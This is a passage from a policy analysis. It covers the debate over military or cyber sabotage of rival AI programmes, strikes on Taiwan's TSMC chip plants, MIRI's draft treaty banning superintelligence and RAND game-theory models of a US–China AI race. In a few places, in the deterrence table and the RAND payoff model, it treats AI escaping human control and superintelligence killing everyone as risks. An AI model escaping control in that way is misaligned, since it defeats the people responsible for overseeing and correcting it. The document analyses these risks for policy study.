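Critics quickly attacked the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think AI sabotage lacks four of these and that the other three are doubtful. They were writing about AI projects in general, mostly with data centres in mind, and some of their objections are weaker if the target is a chip plant. The last column below adjusts for this.

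| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Missile strike on a chip plant |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | Missing: AI improves gradually | Also missing, and the strike would have to come earlier |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Missing: states could hide projects or misjudge them | The plant is visible, but its customers' AI work may not be |
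| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods | Usually clear |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Doubtful: nobody knows what advanced AI attacks could do | Very likely, as the victim's armed forces are intact |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Doubtful: developers can rebuild or move elsewhere | Damage to the plant is likely, a quick effect on AI is not |
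| Weapons do not act on their own | Doubtful: AI may escape control | The same doubt applies |
| Both sides understand the rules | Missing | Missing |

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a government would carry out such a threat, partly because of the taboo on missile strikes against data centres. That taboo may be weaker now than when they wrote, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran did so during an open conflict with the United States, which is very different from striking a rival's AI project in peacetime.

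Wildeford and Delaney worry more about retaliation. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so even milder forms of sabotage might carry some nuclear risk. The leading state could add to a saboteur's doubts by threatening massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding how advanced its AI was. They call this a risky strategy for the United States, but not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without agreed limits.

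*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a different objection. It argues that a state gains nothing by giving in, as mentioned in the previous section. If sabotage would succeed four times in five, a state that carries on still has a one-in-five chance of keeping its programme, which it would certainly lose by halting. The threat therefore gives it little reason to stop, and the saboteur has to keep attacking.

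This objection applies less to chip plants. A state that gave up its superintelligence project could still use its plants to make chips for phones, cars and weapons, so it has something to save by giving in. But it is hard to convince the state that the plants would be safe afterwards.

The debate was also about how large the gap between the two countries would be. Wildeford and Delaney observed that American AI was then only about six months ahead of Chinese AI, and that China could probably steal a leading model. A defender of MAIM replied in the comments under their article that even a short lead could matter in an intelligence explosion, and that stealing a model is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. That may be so, but a state that can narrow the gap by theft has little need for military strikes.

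Delaney later took a more favourable view of MAIM, though he still thought that it probably would not work.

### What leaders believe

A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has no reason to attack anyone to prevent it. Neither does one who thinks it will arrive but spread too quickly for any country to monopolize. But beliefs can also weaken restraint, because a government that does not accept Fearon's reasons for confidence in nuclear deterrence will not be reassured by them.

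There is a little evidence that belief affects policy in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. However, an aggressive response need not include military strikes, and participants in an exercise do not face the consequences of a war.

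Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI may become, leaders can prepare for it, but leaders who are convinced also have more reason to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell the military potential of AGI when its rival is already nervous. He concedes that the US government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with AI companies, which attract investment by making large claims.

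Delaney noted Chinese doubts about today's route to superintelligence. Mueller suggests two other reasons why Beijing might not act, even if it took AGI seriously. Beijing might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, and then copy the results and put them to use faster. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a hawkish American think tank, says that China knows it is behind in both leading AI models and the hardware that runs them, and that it gains by slowing everyone else down while it catches up. This would give China a motive to interfere with American AI even if it had no fear of superintelligence. But NIPP makes this point in a discussion of arms control, and a government that can slow its rivals by negotiating has a safer option than a missile strike.

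AI kept getting better at difficult work in 2026, which has probably weakened restraint based on disbelief in the technology. But a government can accept that AI will be very powerful without believing that a rival will get far enough ahead to dominate it. If Chinese and American systems improve together, both governments will take AI more seriously, but neither will have fallen further behind. Fearon also meant his argument to cover everything from present systems to superintelligence, so it does not depend on AI staying weak, though he worries that a faster arrival would make panicked decisions more likely.

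Official statements are limited evidence of what governments expect from AI. NIPP argues that the formal AI statements Washington and Beijing issued in July 2025 made the same mistake. In its view, they treated AI as a class of weapons that states could count and cap, when it is a general-purpose capability and the real contest is over industrial inputs. If that reading is right, both governments were already thinking of AI partly as a weapon before 2026. But a government may talk up a technology to win a budget, rally allies or improve its position in negotiations, so bolder language about superintelligence from either government since then would not by itself show that it expects to be overpowered.

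Governments' actions on chips are more revealing. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an AI chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China. If he had expected China to develop superintelligence within a few years and use it against the United States, he would have had strong reason to refuse.

### Export controls and cyber sabotage

A state can do a lot to slow a rival's AI before it resorts to bombing. Existing export controls on AI chips and EUV machines achieve part of what an attack on Chinese chip plants would, and the United States can tighten or relax them without killing anyone. The controls work because only a few companies can do each step of chipmaking, which is also why chip plants are tempting targets.

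Miles Brundage, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, describes further steps states could take against a country that broke agreed AI safety rules. They could cut off its access to chip-design software and large cloud-computing services, remotely switch off chips they had sold it, or impose tariffs and embargoes. He reserves military threats for extreme cases.

China has less leverage of this kind over American AI, because it does not supply the machines or chips that American companies depend on. Its strongest economic weapon is probably its dominance in refining rare earths, which go into many kinds of advanced equipment. The sceptics' point about substitutes therefore applies more to an American attack on China than to a Chinese attack on the plants that supply America.

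Both states could also use cyber sabotage. Mueller notes that if an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success can make it worth trying. The attacker may also stay anonymous, which makes retaliation less likely. But attacks small enough to deny may also do less damage. In August 2018 a computer virus not aimed at TSMC spread through several of its plants and stopped production on some machines. TSMC restored its equipment within days and put the loss at about 3% of that quarter's revenue. A deliberate attack could do more harm, but the episode suggests that a well-run company can recover quickly when its machines are physically intact.

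A government can also prepare to live with a rival's success. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whichever country gets to AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly recommends restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Both approaches are attractive to a state that doubts it could stop its rival, because neither requires it to.

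However, less drastic measures may stop working. According to a report that Brundage cites, Chinese engineers have carried hard drives full of data abroad to train models on chips they could not buy at home. Cyberattacks reveal weaknesses that the victim can then repair. A state that has tried such measures and failed has fewer options left and has learned that its rival is determined.

Export controls can even make an attack more attractive. They push Chinese companies towards SMIC, and as SMIC improves, more of China's AI will depend on a few plants that the United States can no longer influence by withholding exports. Controls may also provoke the country they are meant to weaken. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and the American oil embargo that summer was one of the main causes of that desperation.

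Attacking a nuclear power would not be a good choice even for a state that had run out of alternatives. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders, in that position, might risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

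## The view that Taiwan's plants are the likely target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that American AI's dependence on Taiwan's plants gives Beijing an extra reason to use force against an island it already claims. Such an attack would be much less novel than a missile strike on American data centres, since China has spent decades preparing for a war over Taiwan.

### The silicon shield and its reversal

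For a long time the chip industry seemed to make Taiwan safer. The journalist Craig Addison called it a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. China bought so many Taiwanese chips that a war would disrupt its own factories, and the United States had a reason to defend the island because it depended on the same industry.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think American export controls are reversing China's interest in keeping TSMC's plants running. Chinese AI companies have lost most of their access to TSMC's best chips, so they would lose little AI hardware if the plants stopped, while American companies would lose nearly all their new supply. The controls have also left China behind in computing power. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that the country had limited computing power, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek delayed a model because it had too little. China cannot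 easily get more of the best chips, but it could narrow the gap by cutting the American supply.

This reasoning holds for AI chips but much less well for chips in general. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023) put China's chip imports at over $400 billion and its self-sufficiency at about 16%. Many of those imports come from Taiwan and go into phones, cars and other goods that China exports. If China wrecked TSMC to slow American AI, it would also halt many of its own assembly lines.

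Washington can also restore part of Taiwan's "silicon shield" by selling chips to China. TSMC makes the Nvidia H200s that Trump has agreed to let China buy. If Chinese companies came to rely on such chips, a war would again threaten their supply of AI hardware. But the sales would also speed up Chinese AI development, which the export controls are meant to prevent.

Taiwan's chip plants still help shield the island by giving the United States a reason to fight for it. That reason grows stronger as the United States depends more on AI, because it would lose more if Taiwan fell.

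### The closing window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that China may feel it has to hurry. As TSMC's Arizona campus grows, losing Taiwan will do less harm to American AI, so an attack meant to cause that harm would be more effective sooner. Several political events fall in the same few years. Xi Jinping has ordered his armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, a party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and Taiwan and the United States both elect a president in 2028.

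However, they expect politics to remain the most important influence on Beijing's decision, whatever happens in AI, because the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification. Xi also has reasons to wait, including a weak economy and armed forces that have had corruption scandals and lack combat experience.

The caveat does more damage to the window argument than it seems to at first. Suppose an invasion succeeds with probability q. Success gives China the island, which it values at R, and it also cuts off American AI from Taiwan's plants. China would value that at A if the United States had no other source, but the United States can make a fraction s of its AI chips without Taiwan. Before subtracting the cost of the war, China's expected gain is

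q × (R + A(1 − s))

With the invented values R = 10, A = 2, q = 0.5 and s = 0, the gain is 6. If production in Arizona raises s to 0.5, the gain falls to 5.5, but China can make up for that if its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. If R and A are both 6, the same rise in s cuts the gain from 6 to 4.5, and the chance of winning would have to rise to 67% to make up for it. The example suggests that a leader who mainly wants Taiwan should attack when his forces are most likely to win, almost regardless of what TSMC builds in Phoenix.

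China's military is also getting stronger. The American scholars McKinney and Harris (2021) judged in *Broken Nest* that China could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened, and that China would lose less by attacking as its military modernised. If they are right, China gains something by waiting.

Building chip plants in Arizona may also affect q. The construction makes Taiwan's chips a weaker reason for war, but it could also make an invasion safer for China, because the United States might be less willing to defend Taiwan's plants if it needed them less. It's hard to tell which effect is larger.

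If China attacked in 2027 or 2028, outsiders could infer very little about its motive from the timing alone, because the chip window, the party congress and the elections would all fit those dates.

### What Arizona could replace

Without Taiwan, the United States could make only as many AI chips as its own chip plants and packaging plants could both handle.

TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, already makes chips in large numbers. According to Trading Center, the chip designer AMD has shipped millions of server processors from there, and Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026. Neither figure includes AI chips, but TSMC could in principle switch some of that production to them. A phone processor covers about 100 square millimetres and a large AI processor about 800. If Apple's chips are mostly phone processors, they take up roughly 170,000 wafers a year, enough for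 about 10 million large AI processors before losses to defects. This is a crude estimate, and switching products would take months, but the plant could still make a useful number of AI processors in an emergency.

Without Taiwan's packaging plants, the United States could not finish the AI chips it makes. TSMC began early construction on its first Arizona packaging plant only in April 2026 (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026) and plans to open one by 2029 (Brown, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*, 2026). Intel packages chips in New Mexico, but designers would have to adapt their products to its method. Packaging is a bottleneck even with all of Taiwan's plants running (TechSpot, *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs*, 2026). Most of the memory would have to come from South Korea, through waters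 close to the fighting.

So the window hardly narrows before 2029, no matter how many chip plants open in Phoenix. Meanwhile, TSMC is turning sugarcane fields in Taiwan's Chiayi county into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026).

The window doesn't close soon after 2029 either. About 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once the company has finished all the plants it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC gave the same share in April 2025, when the plan was $100 billion smaller, so either the figure hasn't been updated or Taiwan's capacity is growing about as fast as Arizona's. TechSpot notes that the latest plants have no construction timetable and that their pace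 depends on demand. TSMC also starts its newest processes in Taiwan. It expects to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips there in 2028, according to TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*. Arizona may not have reached 2 nanometres by then.

A 30% share would meet more of the need for AI chips than it sounds, because phones and laptops use a lot of leading-edge capacity and a government at war could put AI first. But a share that large is a prospect for the 2030s. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick estimated that there would be no real independence before 2030, and their estimate has held up well even though TSMC has since greatly expanded its plans.

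### Deprivation, blockade and denial

People who talk about "bombing TSMC" may mean acts by opposing sides with opposite aims.

| Act | Who would do it | Aim | What happens to America's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivation strike | China | Keep Taiwan's chips from the United States | It stops until someone rebuilds the plants |
| Blockade or invasion | China | Gain control of Taiwan | It stops during the fighting or blockade, and perhaps for years afterwards |
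| Denial strike | The United States or Taiwan | Keep the plants from China | It stops, if the invasion has not stopped it already |

Only the deprivation strike is an attack on chip plants to hold back a rival's AI, so the closing window matters most for this act. It is also the act China is least likely to choose. By itself, the strike would kill people China regards as its own citizens, destroy the most valuable industry on territory it claims, and risk war with the United States, without getting it the island. In the formula above, such a strike brings China A without R, and it would probably make R harder to get later.

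Powers-Riggs and Bresnick mostly consider a larger scenario, in which China takes control of Taiwan and stops the flow of chips at the same time. An invasion or a blockade could do this without an attack on the chip plants, because the plants run on imported fuel and materials and their chips reach customers by ship and aircraft.

A blockade would let China apply pressure gradually and stop if the risks grew too high. But the plants would survive and could resume shipments once China lifted it, so a blockade would be more useful for extracting concessions from Washington than for holding American AI back permanently.

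China might also have a commercial motive for depriving others of these plants. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* reports a scenario from the blog Semiconductor Business Intelligence, in which China wrecks the chip industries of Taiwan and South Korea to become the largest maker itself. Taiwan has 22% of world capacity, South Korea 28% and China 12%. China's share would then rise to 24% (12 of the remaining 50), not to about a third as the article claims. If only Taiwan's plants were destroyed, it would rise to about 15%. These shares cover chips of every kind, and China would still be unable to make the best ones in quantity.

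### The broken nest

Denial has received far more public discussion than deprivation. McKinney and Harris took their title from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg could stay whole beneath a broken nest. They doubted that the United States would win a great-power war, and also that Beijing believed the United States would fight one. They therefore proposed to deter an invasion by making Taiwan not worth taking, rather than by threatening such a war.

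McKinney and Harris's main proposal was a threat to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. Chinese industry would lose its most important chip supplier in the middle of a war, and the economic damage would last for years. Beijing might not believe a Taiwanese government would do this, so they suggested a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once someone had confirmed an invasion. They do not discuss the consequences of a false alarm. The United States would also offer refuge to Taiwan's chip engineers and lead a sanctions campaign. They cited Sweden as a precedent because it threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War.

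Later accounts often misdescribe this as a plan for an American attack. In *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, Kumar (2026) writes that a US Army journal advocated bombing TSMC's plants. McKinney and Harris did want Washington to help plan the destruction of the plants, but their strategy depended on the United States doing nothing that China would regard as an act of war.

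They also proposed that Taiwan publicise plans to hit chip plants on the Chinese mainland with missiles, including an SMIC plant in Shanghai. This is one of the few specific public proposals to strike China's own chip plants. Its purpose was to deter an invasion, but carrying out the strikes could also set back Chinese AI.

*Broken Nest* appeared eleven months before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The controls weakened Taiwan's threat to destroy its own plants, as well as the silicon shield, because they had already cut China off from the AI chips it would have lost. Losing ordinary chips would still hurt China badly.

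Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, consider the threat to destroy Taiwan's plants weak because China cares more about Taiwan than about its chips. They add that if the United States advised Taiwan to destroy the plants, the Taiwanese government might conclude that American help was not coming. They also argue that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan once the plants were gone. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their own missiles, and favors a chip embargo on China instead.

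### O'Brien, Moulton and the French fleet

Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, went further than McKinney and Harris. In an interview for Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* (2023), he said that the United States and its allies would never let the plants fall into Chinese hands, because China would then control chips much as OPEC controls oil. Asked whether the plants would really be gone, he answered, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." He had been out of office for two years and did not say that any plan existed.

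O'Brien compared the decision to Britain's attack on the French fleet in 1940. France, Britain's ally, had just surrendered to Germany, and Churchill's government feared that Hitler would get the French warships. On 3 July, as part of Operation Catapult, the Royal Navy gave the French squadron at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria a few hours to join the British, sail out of German reach or sink its ships. When the French admiral refused, the British opened fire, sinking one battleship, damaging others and killing nearly 1,300 French sailors. Kumar reports that the attack has become a reference point in policy circles that discuss TSMC.

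The comparison shows that a democracy will sometimes destroy a friend's property, and kill its people, to keep something valuable from an enemy. But later events weaken O'Brien's argument. The French navy had promised never to let Germany have the ships, and when German troops moved to seize the main fleet at Toulon in November 1942, its crews sank it. Churchill could not have known in 1940 that the French would keep their promise. Still, the case suggests that an ally may be willing to destroy its own assets, and that attacking it first can be a terrible mistake. Unlike France, Taiwan would also presumably still be fighting.

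Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, raised the idea of a denial strike again in May 2023, on a panel about competition with China. According to the Taipei Times (2023), the full video shows him mentioning a threat to "blow up TSMC" as one of the ideas in circulation and adding that it was not necessarily the best one. Michele Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, called it a terrible idea that would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Moulton replied that he was not promoting it, but that American policymakers were actively debating such ideas. Many reports nonetheless quoted him as if he had proposed it, and a Chinese state television programme posted a shortened clip.

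Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, responded within days. According to Taiwan News, he said the armed forces had a duty to protect the island's strategic resources and would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities. The commentator Brian Hioe (2023) wrote that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan would resist it by force. An American denial strike during an invasion could therefore set the United States against the country it was supposed to be helping, which is roughly what happened to Britain and France at Mers-el-Kébir.

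### Whether captured plants would work

Taiwanese officials say that nobody needs to bomb the plants because China could not run them. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in October 2022 that even if China captured the plants, it would not be able to get chips from them.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* expands on this objection. Chip plants need constant support from foreign suppliers, including the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines lay down films on wafers and find defects in them. If China took Taiwan, Washington could forbid these companies to help. China would then struggle to maintain the machines in the captured plants, which would soon fall behind their competitors. Talk of destroying the plants also gives Chinese propagandists material. In March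 2023 China's foreign minister publicly accused the United States of having a secret "plan for the destruction of Taiwan".

The machines might stop working even before spare parts run out. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the EUV machines if China invades, and that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do so remotely. The story, which appears in the South China Morning Post as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, relies on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment. But Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already hinted at something similar in public. He said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave the plants inoperable, according to insideHPC's *TSMC's ASML chip machines can be remotely shut down* (2024).

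The plants might not fail completely. China has kept SMIC's plants running despite years of American restrictions, and it might restart some of TSMC's older production lines. Yadav and Reason think governments would probably struggle to keep effective sanctions in place after an invasion. They warn that if the engineers stayed and the supplies kept coming, TSMC's plants could end Chinese AI's shortage of computing power. Both are big assumptions, and a strict embargo in the first few years looks like a much safer way to prevent this than an air raid on an ally.

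The Council's objection is therefore a strong argument against denial strikes, but it does not answer the case for deprivation. A Chinese government that wanted to hold back American AI would only need to stop the plants from supplying the United States, and would not have to run them itself. An embargo, an exodus of engineers and a remote shutdown would each help it do that. As Washington and Taipei make it more certain that the plants would stop in an invasion, Beijing can be more confident that invading would cut American AI off from the plants' chips.

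The Council's other main point is a better answer to the deprivation case. It argues that China wanted Taiwan long before the island had a chip industry and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. On that view, the prospect of capturing or destroying TSMC is unlikely to decide whether China goes to war, but it could affect how China fights. A government that had already chosen to invade would have less reason to spare the plants if it feared American AI and expected to get no chips from them itself.

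## The view that force should only enforce an agreement

Every strike discussed so far would be part of a contest between states. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects that contest because he thinks nobody could win it. He expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, including its builders. He accepts force only as a last resort to enforce a ban that also binds the states enforcing it.

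### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

Yudkowsky brought this view to a wide audience in his 2023 TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train most AI), cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lower the cap over time and track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also rejected talk of arms races, calling anyone who engaged in it "a fool".

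The passage is about data centres. Its only measure for the chip supply is tracking sales, and it does not mention bombing chip plants.

Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, made this sound like a preference for nuclear war. Yudkowsky later explained on Twitter that he meant the risk of nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

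In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. They propose an international ban, which governments would use force to uphold if all else failed. Someone who accepts their argument has no reason to bomb a rival's chip plants to get ahead, but has as much reason to stop an ally, or their own country's companies, as to stop an enemy.

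### Inspecting the chip supply

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, turns the idea into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and make up its first Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Nobody could train an AI with more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training runs above 10^22 operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

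A cap on computing power will not limit AI ability for long if training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, five years from now a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

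Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the plant through packaging and sale to a declared data centre, and would also monitor makers of high-bandwidth memory. A plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit yearly production so no member could stockpile chips and then leave.

Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but selling chipmaking machines would need the whole council's consent. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. AI chips go out of date within a few years, but a plant can supply new ones for much longer.

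They think inspection is feasible because so few plants are involved. By their account, TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. This concentration also makes the plants tempting targets.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It let inspectors wait outside former missile factories and weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left. A chip's purpose is harder to see from outside than a missile's, but specialised circuits and large amounts of high-bandwidth memory distinguish AI chips from phone chips.

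Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem, since Beijing would object to treating it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for Taiwan's nuclear program. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### When the draft allows force

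A member could take "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, was working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules or about to start. It would not have to prove intent, because the draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence. Except in an emergency, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would come first.

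The permitted actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would have to publish its targets and say what would make it stop, and it could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for regime change. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

The list of actions includes disabling facilities "directly enabling AI development", though it does not name chip plants. A breach of the rules on chip production is one of the grounds for action, and the article on withdrawal counts chipmaking equipment among the assets that could enable superintelligence. On the most natural reading, members could therefore strike a plant that made AI chips without inspection, but not one that was open to inspectors.

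Scher and colleagues justify such force by the right of self-defence and call it "pre-emptive", although most of it would be preventive. The legal case is weakest against countries that never signed the agreement. A reader commenting on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-member that has not attacked a member first. Yudkowsky concedes that this would be extraordinary but cites Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. The reader replied that the raid was itself unlawful.

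### How an agreement changes the incentives

Inspections would let a state threaten to strike a rival's chip plant only if the rival broke their agreement. Without an agreement, it is hard to make such a threat conditional. The rival would know how to keep the plant safe from attack, and the state making the threat would have a count of the chips instead of having to assume the worst.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, worked out when two countries would hold back without any threat of attack. Each chooses a cautious or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the cautious one still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, for example because an AI escapes control. Mutual caution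 is stable if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, it is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and they end up with 5 each instead of the 6 each they would get if both were cautious. If c is 3, neither gains by abandoning mutual caution. But mutual acceleration is also stable, so caution lasts only if each country believes the other will hold back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs reliable ways to verify what the other side is doing.

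In a second version of the model, the race lasts many rounds and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 1 again. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1. Countries that wait until AGI looks close will therefore find it harder to agree.

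The model has no military option, but one is easy to add. With c at 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7 instead of 6, so an expected penalty of more than 1 would keep it cautious. If it sees only a 10% chance that anyone would attack, the attack would have to lower its payoff by more than 10, which is everything it would get from reaching AGI first. A shared belief in the danger (a higher c) reduces the need for such threats.

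Such an agreement would still do little to justify striking chip plants rather than data centres. Scher and colleagues would let existing AI chips keep running under supervision. By their figures, 16 H100s would need two years for a training run of 10^24 operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours, and could finish a run a thousand times larger in about four months. A state that expelled the inspectors would use the chips it already had, so the other members would have to disable its data centres.

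Scher and colleagues considered a harsher agreement that would dismantle both the chips and the industry that makes them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and a new chip plant would be an early warning that others could act on. They decided that the longer warning was not clearly worth losing all uses of AI chips.

### Restraint without threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each country would also watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and protect its AI industry and wider society against disruption. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by making the first strike a standing policy.

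His argument depends on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the other. He admits that leaders who expected a sudden leap might still be tempted to attack.

Frelinger and Mueller also draw lessons from the Cold War. They say their "rideout" strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, not to win the race or slow it.

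MIRI's draft treaty and Mazarr's plan conflict over where to keep AI chips. Scher and colleagues want them in a limited number of declared sites that other countries can inspect and, if necessary, disable, but this would also make a country that signed the treaty easier to attack. Mazarr wants parts of the AI industry hidden, dispersed and hardened, which would make inspection harder. The conflict is much milder for chip plants, because everyone knows where the big ones are. Their owners would worry about trade secrets, but admitting inspectors would not reveal many new targets.

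Resilience also doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a country could protect itself perfectly against its rival, and its own AI could still kill its people. Scher and colleagues accept that the ban would sacrifice useful AI and give up the American lead, which would be a great loss if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong.

### A violator with nuclear weapons

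The main objection to enforcing a ban by force is that no government would bomb a nuclear power for breaking it. The objection is serious because the two countries most able to build superintelligence both have nuclear weapons. The draft's procedures are also weakest against these two, because a surprise inspection needs the council's consensus and either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide alone whether to attack.

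Yudkowsky replies that governments would take the risk if they believed that a training run could kill their entire populations. He wants them to say so well in advance, so that a violator does not expect them to back down. This is consistent, but if the belief were that widespread, the violator's leaders would probably share it and not want to build superhuman AI. The threat matters most when only one side is convinced, and then the other side would see a strike as aggression. Yudkowsky said that he did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

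A better reply is that enforcement need not involve bombs. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could fit switches that let each permanently shut down the other's AI chips, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. Turning off a data centre would be far less likely to start a nuclear war than bombing it. But secure versions of these controls do not exist yet, and Scher and colleagues think they would take another two to five years to develop. A country with its own chip plants could also make chips without these controls, so inspecting the plants would matter even more.

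The threat of force is much more believable against third countries. Most have neither nuclear weapons nor a leading-edge chip industry, and the United States and China could together stop them with sanctions long before considering an air raid. The objection therefore doesn't affect most of the agreement, but it does undermine the idea that the two countries would enforce it against each other with missiles. Mazarr's plan avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone to attack.

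### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about these risks. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing AI models before release and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

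Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's risks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

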